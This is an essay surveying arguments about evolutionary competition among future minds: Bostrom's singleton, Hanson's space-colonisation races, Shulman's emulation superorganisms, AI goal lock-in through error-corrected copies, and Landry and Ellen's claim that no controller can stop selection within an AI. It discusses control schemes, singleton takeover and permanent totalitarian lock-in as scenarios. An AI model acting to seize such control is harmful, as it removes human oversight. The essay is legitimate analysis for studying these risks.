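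A tax that cut the workers' copying by 5%, to 1.045, would reverse the trend, but only if it reached everyone. Workers who escaped the tax would grow from 1% of the population to half of it in about 99 generations. This is why Bostrom thinks only a singleton could protect the minds that enjoy life. A singleton is a world order with one decision-maker at the top, able to prevent threats to its own rule. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent AI, and a fast takeoff in one place would make it more likely. Bostrom later wrote in *What is a Singleton?* that a singleton could deliberately reshape the fitness function, the rule that determines which traits leave the most copies.

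These scenarios show only that competition could remove consciousness and pleasure. Nobody knows whether certain kinds of efficient thinking are always conscious. If they are, selection will preserve consciousness. Bostrom's argument requires only that people value at least one thing that hinders success more than it helps. People value so many things that this is probably true.

### Competition among the stars

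Hanson agrees that only a singleton could control evolution. Hanson (2003) wrote in an online discussion that without unified control over the universe, nobody takes over evolution in the long run, and the preferences that last are those that produce the most descendants. But he expects competition to continue, and he is less worried about it than Bostrom is.

His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an early stage of it, in which software emulations of human brains do nearly all the work. Employers can always copy another worker, so wages fall until they barely cover the cost of the hardware. Most emulations descend from fewer than a thousand people, chosen for their productivity. Hanson still thinks most of them would have lives worth living, as poor, hard-working people often have.

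Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, had already examined competition to settle other stars. In his model, settlers reach a star, build up resources there and launch "seeds", craft that can found new colonies. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star system many light years away, so whoever lands first keeps it. If settlers' values vary, colonies can act on those values, and expansion continues long enough, the settlers at the front will be those who advance fastest.

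Suppose the stars are 10 light years apart and the seeds travel at half the speed of light, so each trip takes 20 years. Settlers who spend 1,000 years at each star advance 10 light years every 1,020 years, while those who spend only 100 years advance the same distance every 120 years, which is 8.5 times as fast. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, the faster settlers could reach about 600 times as much space in the same time, and the slower ones would arrive at stars that were already taken.

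At the very front, only one of a colony's seeds survives, on average, to found another colony. If more survived, some settlers could trade the surplus for speed, for example by leaving earlier with fewer seeds, and they would become the new front. Because so many seeds die, toughness is extremely valuable. If a plain seed has a one in a trillion chance of surviving a journey, a seed with half the risk per light year has a one in a million chance, the square root of the original. A colony would therefore do as well with a million of the tougher seeds as with a trillion plain ones.

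Hanson compares the first wave of settlers to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. More patient settlers could live on what remained, and Hanson acknowledges that he has hardly considered them. They might not be far behind, since a second wave moving at 79% of the first wave's speed would have covered about half as much volume at any given time.

The model also needs many generations for selection to act on. *Space races* points out that Hanson's settlers make short hops, whereas long-range settlement involves few generations. Crossing a billion light years takes 100 million hops of 10 light years, but only ten hops of 100 million. Selection could do little to change settlers' values in ten generations, especially if they copy themselves accurately.

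According to Hanson (2008), our descendants' behaviour on the frontier depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Distance makes coordination harder later, because colonies 1,000 light years apart need 2,000 years to exchange a question and an answer. A singleton could not govern such colonies by sending orders, so it would have to send settlers whose goals it could trust to stay the same.

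### Copied minds as superorganisms

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how competition itself might produce such reliable agents. A superorganism here is a group of related emulations that are willing to be deleted to further the group's aims, somewhat as a worker bee dies for its hive.

This willingness would be profitable. A company could save an emulation when it was most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this could raise productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour or so. The company could also try different teaching methods on thousands of copies and keep only the best students. Emulations that wanted to survive would object to all of this. In a market where wages barely paid for hardware, superorganisms could outbid these emulations for the computers they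 needed to live. *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Shulman, 2010) extended the argument to other intelligent programs.

Once superorganisms exist, they could use the same methods to end competition. A ruler could test a saved mind's loyalty thoroughly and fill an army, a police force and a civil service with copies of it. Each copy would work only briefly before a fresh one replaced it, so that experience could not change its loyalties.

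Rival superorganisms could also use saved minds to enforce treaties. They could form inspection teams with members from every side, limit them to short public messages, and regularly reset them to their saved states. The inspectors could then report a forbidden weapon without taking military secrets home. Shulman concludes that emulations would make a singleton easier to form. He thinks this could prevent destructive competition but could also allow a permanent totalitarian government to arise.

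Hanson's reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, argues that sharing values is harder than Shulman assumes. It seems to become harder as groups grow, since the parts of one brain share values more closely than the members of a family do, and the members of a firm more closely than the citizens of a nation. Much of the gain Shulman describes could come from ordinary contracts, because an emulation could agree before it was created that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Hanson also thinks a group that keeps returning to one saved mind would innovate less. Copies that specialise in different jobs may be impossible to merge, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist.

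This is a good objection to the idea that one superorganism would outcompete everyone else. The objection is weaker against a superorganism that already rules the world, because such a superorganism has no rival to fall behind and could accept slower innovation in return for stability. Hanson's examples from nature and human history also involve creatures that cannot save and restore their minds.

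### How error correction could preserve goals

Resetting a mind to a saved version works only while that version stays intact. In *AGI and Lock-in*, an October 2022 report on Forethought's website, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI could keep it intact almost indefinitely. "Lock-in" means that a society's main features become stable for an extremely long time. An earlier essay, *Weak point in “most important century”*, called its author's main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it.

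Governments have changed partly because rulers die and their successors want different things, but AI systems need not age. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution run by AI systems could store detailed records of its goals, including complete minds that understood them, in many places. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, they think it could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

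Digital storage makes this plausible because independent copies can be used to correct one another. Suppose each copy of an item has a one-in-a-million chance of corruption between checks. If the system keeps three copies and overwrites any copy that disagrees with the other two, it can fail only when at least two are corrupt. The chance that both copies in a given pair are corrupt is one in a trillion, and there are three possible pairs, so the chance of failure at each check is about three in a trillion. The table extends this calculation to a record of a trillion items.

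| Copies | Chance that an item is wrong after a check | Errors expected in the whole record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | a million at each check |
| 3 | 3 in a trillion | 3 at each check |
| 5 | 1 in 10^17 | 1 in 100,000 checks |
| 7 | 3.5 in 10^23 | 1 in about 29 billion checks |

With yearly checks, seven copies should preserve every item for about twice the present age of the universe. An altered version could not spread, because the next vote would erase it. This record, at least, would have no lasting variation, so one of Lewontin's conditions would fail.

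The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that a single fault corrupts every copy, adding copies cannot bring the risk below one in a billion, which is over 300 times the three-copy figure. A flaw in the voting program could corrupt every copy, as could an enemy with access to every site. Engineers could reduce this risk by using different kinds of hardware in different places, but the remaining risk would be harder to calculate.

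A perfect record also does not guarantee that anyone will keep following it the same way. The US constitution has banned "cruel and unusual punishments" in the same words since 1791, but the Supreme Court did not decide until 2005 that they ruled out executing people for crimes committed as minors. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that the institution could restart an original mind and ask what it thinks of a new situation. This is better than relying on a text, but a mind restarted after a million years would depend on the AI systems of that time to explain the world to it, so those systems could influence its verdict.

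### The argument that no controller can keep up

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen think such precautions are bound to fail. Ellen, who works on AI safety and regards Landry as his mentor, argues in a 2025 essay that a superintelligence able to maintain itself without people is a changing population of parts.

A superintelligent AI's chips, sensors and power stations wear out, so it must keep making new ones. No two parts are physically identical, and some differences will make a part, or the software it carries, more likely to be kept and reproduced. In this account, selection acts on everything a part does, including effects that nobody has recorded. New variants would come mostly from the AI's own learning and could spread across existing hardware without waiting for new machines.

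The second half of the argument is that this would kill people. Machines can survive a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than people can, and making them requires extreme conditions, such as the roughly 1,400°C needed to melt silicon. Variants that help hardware persist would therefore tend to change the Earth in ways that people could not survive.

To prevent this, a controller would have to detect what all the parts were doing, predict the consequences, compare them with its goals and correct any that were harmful. Landry and Ellen argue that it could model only a tiny fraction of the effects, and the harmful variants it missed would be the ones that spread. Intelligence would not necessarily help. The single-celled parasite *Toxoplasma* makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats, although a rat is far more capable than the parasite.

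One reader of Ellen's essay proposed storing the controller's mind and goals so redundantly that they could never change, and letting it direct simpler machines that could change. Ellen replied that a flipped bit is easy to correct by comparing it with the original, but a system that keeps learning has no original for what it ought to have learned. Harm can also come from a combination of parts that each look normal. He also asked what would correct the controller's own errors, and what would correct the corrector. Majority voting solves this problem for stored data, because the copies help to correct one another and none has to be in charge, but it does not solve it for newly learned behaviour.

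Another reader asked how a single AI could evolve if it had no rivals. Ellen answered that its parts are the population. Cancer cells evolve this way inside a body. But selection can accumulate changes only if the parts pass on their differences. If factories build every replacement from a stored design, a chip that happens to run unusually well does not pass that advantage on. The factories also vary, and what existing parts do could affect what the factories build, so some differences might still be passed on, though much less reliably than through genes.

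A third reader suspected that selection would be so weak, and the AI so good at correcting errors, that no effect would be measurable before the Sun dies. Ellen expects human extinction within a few hundred years at most, but says he can't calculate the actual rate. He cites the growth of energy use, which he says would produce enough waste heat within 400 years for the Earth's surface to melt lead. This shows that such growth can't continue on Earth for that long, but not how fast selection would work inside an AI that was trying to prevent it.

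Proof that selection would occur is not proof that it would escape control. Ellen says that anyone who denies that evolution would occur must assume that none of quadrillions of variants ever gains the slightest advantage. But the AI needs only to remove variants faster than they spread. If a variant part leads to an average of 1.1 parts like itself in each generation, inspectors who destroy a fifth of them reduce that average to 0.88, and the line dies out. The inspectors don't need to predict everything a variant might do, just as people can kill a bacterium with boiling water without knowing all the bacterium's effects.

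A variant that the inspectors could not detect would keep its growth factor of 1.1 per generation, and if it survived its first few generations, it could grow from one part to a billion in about 217 generations. Landry and Ellen would need to show that such variants must arise and that they would do fatal harm before routine replacement or a change in the inspections removed them, but they have not shown either. Their argument does give a reason to doubt that copying a goal exactly is enough to keep a large physical system pursuing it.

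Animals are good at suppressing cells that multiply at the body's expense because animals that were bad at it left fewer descendants. A singleton would have no ancestors selected in this way and no competitors, so it would have to design adequate defences without the selection among animals that produced ours.

### Whether good values must lose

Bostrom may overlook some alternatives when he argues that only a singleton could end harmful selection. Guive Assadi (2023) uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the rise of agriculture. Early farmers were often less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farmland fed more people, and farming groups displaced many hunter-gatherers.

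Assadi considers three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future. The first is a world government, which could form voluntarily or by conquest. The second is strong coordination among separate powers, which need not share goals, since technology may make it easier for each to verify that the others keep their promises. The third is a strong advantage for defence over attack. If a country can easily defend what it has, it need not imitate a more ruthless neighbour. Several powers could then coexist without a singleton above them, each controlling selection within its own borders.

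In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the problem in two. Some kinds of competition leave everyone worse off. For example, two countries in an arms race would both prefer smaller arsenals, so each has a reason to accept an enforceable treaty. The harder case is when good values are themselves a disadvantage.

Agents with good values may not be at a competitive disadvantage. Christiano has discussed the assumption that they can copy any strategy their rivals use. For example, someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people could gather resources exactly as a rival who wants to fill it with paperclips does, then use them differently. Carlsmith thinks biological humans will eventually be hopeless competitors in almost every kind of work, but AI systems could still compete on their behalf.

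This strategy may fail against what Carlsmith calls locusts, agents that value only expansion and the consumption of resources. A paperclip maker might agree to slow down to save material for paperclips, but locusts would gain nothing from such an agreement. Good agents would also be at a disadvantage if winning required cruelty they refused to commit, or if they had to protect fragile humans.

How much the locusts would gain is uncertain. Shulman, considering the same contest, thinks that spreading happiness through space would be little harder than just spreading. Settlers could expand at full speed first and use most of each star's resources for good lives afterwards. But under Hanson's rule that the first to arrive keeps a star, even a small difference in speed matters. Suppose locusts start 1,000 light years away from happier settlers, at the same time, and travel 1% faster. The happier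 settlers arrive first only within a sphere about 50,000 light years in radius, and the locusts get everything outside it. If the locusts were only 0.001% faster, the radius would be about 50 million light years, still a tiny part of the visible universe. The happier settlers would therefore have to match the locusts' speed almost exactly, start well ahead of them, or be able to stop them.

Competition therefore need not eliminate good values, but they would be safest if somebody prevented locusts from appearing in the first place.

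### The price of preventing competition

Stopping evolution could require watching everyone who might build or become a competitor. Shulman mentions that there could be one loyal copy for each of the other residents. The power could use the same system to enforce a liberal constitution or to make any opposition impossible.

*What is a Singleton?* describes the main risk of a singleton as putting all our eggs in one basket. If one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, others may overtake it, but a singleton has no rivals to overtake it. If any government has a 10% chance of becoming a tyranny, the chance that ten independent governments all do so is one in ten billion, while the chance for a singleton is still 10%. This calculation overstates the safety of a divided world, because one successful tyranny might conquer its neighbours or force them to imitate it.

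Error correction makes the initial choice of goals more important, because it preserves bad goals as faithfully as good ones. The founders of a singleton would also have to choose early, before settlers dispersed too far to control, and perhaps long before anyone understood which goals were worth keeping. The founders could let later generations change the goals, for example by a vote every thousand years. But the factions best at winning votes would then gain influence, whatever else they wanted, and selection would resume.
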